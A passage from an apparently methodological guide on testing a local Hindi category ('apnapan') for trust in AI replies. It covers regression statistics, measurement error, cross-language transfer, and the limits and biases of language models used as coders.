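Hindi-speaking users rate their trust in the 400 replies. Ten imported categories explain 30% of the variance in trust, and adding *apnapan* raises this to 36%. The F statistic compares the gain with the variance that is still unexplained:

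$$F = \frac{R^2_{\text{new}} - R^2_{\text{old}}}{(1 - R^2_{\text{new}})/(n - k - 1)} = \frac{.06}{.64/388} \approx 36$$

With *n* = 400 replies and *k* = 11 categories, there are 388 degrees of freedom. An *F* value above about 3.9 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so a gain this large would almost never occur by chance. *Apnapan* explains .06/.70, or nearly 9%, of the variance that the imported list missed.

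If the figure had risen only to 30.2%, F would be .002/(.698/388), or about 1.1. The local category would have done no better than a column of random numbers, which would raise the explained variance by .70/389 on average, also about 0.2 percentage points. With 4,000 replies, the same gain would be significant, with an F of about 11, but it would still be only 0.2 points, so it is better to judge the size of the gain before its significance.

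Even the gain of six points needs checking, for several reasons.

The replies are not independent. Users may trust one model's 40 replies more than another's for reasons outside the categories. If the 400 replies carry only as much information as 100 independent ones, F falls to .06/(.64/88), or about 8, which would still be significant but much weaker evidence.

The team may also have tried many local categories. If it tested 20 useless ones separately, the chance that at least one passed the 5% test would be 1 − .95²⁰, or about 64%. The safest remedy is to choose the category using half of the requests and test it on the other half.

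A subtler problem is that measurement error can make a copy of an imported category appear to add something new. Suppose that *apnapan* is just benevolence under another name, that benevolence alone would explain 36% of the variance in trust if raters measured it perfectly, and that each of the two scores has a reliability of .60. The table shows what happens when the team averages scores from more raters for each reply.

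| Raters per reply | Reliability of each score | Benevolence alone | Both scores | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .60 | 21.6% | 27.0% | 5.4 points |
| 3 | .82 | 29.5% | 32.4% | 2.9 points |
| 10 | .94 | 33.8% | 34.8% | 1.1 points |

With one rater, the duplicate adds almost as much as the "successful" local category in the main example. The second score helps only because averaging two noisy measurements of the same thing reduces the noise. With more raters, the duplicate's gain shrinks towards zero, while the gain from a category that measures something different mostly remains or grows. Psychologists comparing local and imported personality scales face the same problem, since many of those scales have alphas around .60.

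### Step 9: carrying the categories to another language

Once a category passes in Hindi, the team can test it with speakers of Russian or Tamil. These speakers need a translated rule but should write their own examples, because a Hindi example about an elder brother may mean little elsewhere. The team then repeats the agreement check and the joint analysis and compares the loadings. It can compare average scores only if both the loadings and the intercepts are equal.

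Coders can reach good agreement in each language. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) scored models' replies about coercive control in nine languages against a single codebook. On the main outcome, agreement between coders ranged from .77 to .97 depending on the language. Native speakers of each language also reviewed a sample of the translated material, including items flagged during back-translation.

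Back-translation can fail to show that a local meaning has been lost. If one translator renders *apnapan* as "warmth" and another translates "warmth" back as the usual Hindi word for friendliness, both have translated reasonably, but the idea of belonging is gone. A better test is to translate the Hindi team's replies into Russian and see whether Russian speakers can separate the ones high in *apnapan* from the merely friendly ones. They may do so without having a word for it, as the Americans did in the experiment on *amae*. If they can't, the category stays on the Hindi list but is left out of comparisons between the two languages.

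### When a language model does the coding

Three speakers scoring 400 replies on 11 categories make 13,200 judgments, so most teams will want a language model to do some of the scoring. Recent evidence on how well models do this is partly encouraging. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with a dataset's original annotators about as well as those annotators agreed with one another (about .44 versus .45). On a second dataset, the two models matched the original labels better than newly recruited human coders did.

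English instructions can also work for texts in other languages. In *Introducing HALC* (2025), a single English prompt produced reliable coding of Spanish and German party manifestos. The model's main errors were on the American manifestos, where it coded general talk of national values or border security as being about migration.

In these studies, people had already chosen the categories, and a category such as migration is usually explicit in the text. Implicit meanings are harder to identify. ChatGPT did not find the theme of fate in any of the 30 Japanese interviews with any of the three analytic approaches Sakaguchi and colleagues requested, although the human researcher had identified it. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because she had met the interviewees while ChatGPT had only the transcripts, and the model is now old. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI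 for Vulnerable Populations* (2026) similarly reports that a model's codes tended to paraphrase and that its codes for power dynamics were scattered across several categories. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) adds that ethnographies often describe behaviour that puzzles outsiders.

A model's errors may also lean in one direction. In *Cultural Alignment and Biases in Qualitative Coding*, GPT-4o agreed more with the American coders than with the Chinese or Indian ones, even when the prompt told it to take a Chinese or Indian perspective. The students were American, so the American coders may have understood them best, but the prompt should still have moved the model away from the American coders. The four models that Kostina and colleagues tested all found the value of security in the Chinese interviews more often than the experts did. Combining several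 models improved the overall results, but a majority vote can't remove an error that all the models share.

The main danger for a local taxonomy is that the model translates while it codes. An English prompt makes this more likely. In *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity Scores*, researchers gave a model English instructions and psychiatric interviews in other languages, mostly Spanish and Korean. The model usually explained its scores in English, and wrote entirely in Spanish in only nine of 57 cases. Its scores were still fairly accurate, since the rating scale was fixed in advance. But when the categories come from the explanations, explaining in English can erase distinctions that English lacks.

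Other stages can have the same effect. A model that merges labels it treats as duplicates may merge *apnapan* with friendliness. When asked to optimise a codebook, GPT-5 changed the code names that van den Berkmortel had given it, so he had to match them to the originals by hand. Human coders translate too, as he and his colleague did when they coded the Dutch articles in English from the start to avoid keeping two sets of codes.

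The team can detect the problem by having Hindi speakers label a sample of replies in Hindi, without seeing the model's labels, and comparing the two sets of labels before anyone translates them. Suppose speakers labelled 40 replies *apnapan* and another 40 *lihaaz*, and the model labelled the same 80 in English.

| Speakers' label | Model's label "warmth" | Model's label "respect" |
|---|---|---|
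| *Apnapan* | 36 | 4 |
| *Lihaaz* | 30 | 10 |

The model used "warmth" for 30 of the 40 *lihaaz* replies, so its label hardly separates the two ideas. If the team had first translated both Hindi terms as "warmth", they would have hidden this error, because the model would have appeared to agree with the speakers on 66 of the 80 replies, or about 83%.

The team can then repeat the coding with Hindi instructions and Hindi answers. If the model now separates the two groups, the English wording was the problem. If it labels nearly everything with one Hindi word, it probably can't apply the distinction, and speakers will have to score those headings themselves.

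Researchers can test an automated judge by planting errors. Yao and colleagues used a model to check whether participants' replies fitted the values they had ranked by importance, and it found a fit in 95.3% of cases. When they swapped each participant's top two values, it still found a fit in 84.5%. The order made some difference, but the judge accepted most of the false rankings, so the 95.3% figure is weak evidence on its own that the replies fitted the rankings.

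Human coders can overlook themes too. Both models in the Dutch study identified praise of nurses as heroes as a main theme, which van den Berkmortel had played down because he had studied the same articles before. The models were less reliable at applying his codes, with agreement of about .50 compared with .70 between the two human coders, partly because the models split passages into smaller pieces. A sensible procedure is for speakers to make their own list first, then have a model suggest additional headings and decide which to keep. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, models also tried to write the codebook, but establishing which categories two readers would apply in the same way required human labels and a person's rulings.

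In *Preserving Participant Meaning in AI-Mediated Multilingual Qualitative Research*, Oluka and Mashau point out that small changes that look harmless individually can add up as each stage builds on the last. They recommend keeping every version of the source, recording the model and prompt behind each change, and linking each final claim to the original words. Anyone who doubted that a Hindi reply showed "warmth" could then look up what the speaker had said about it.
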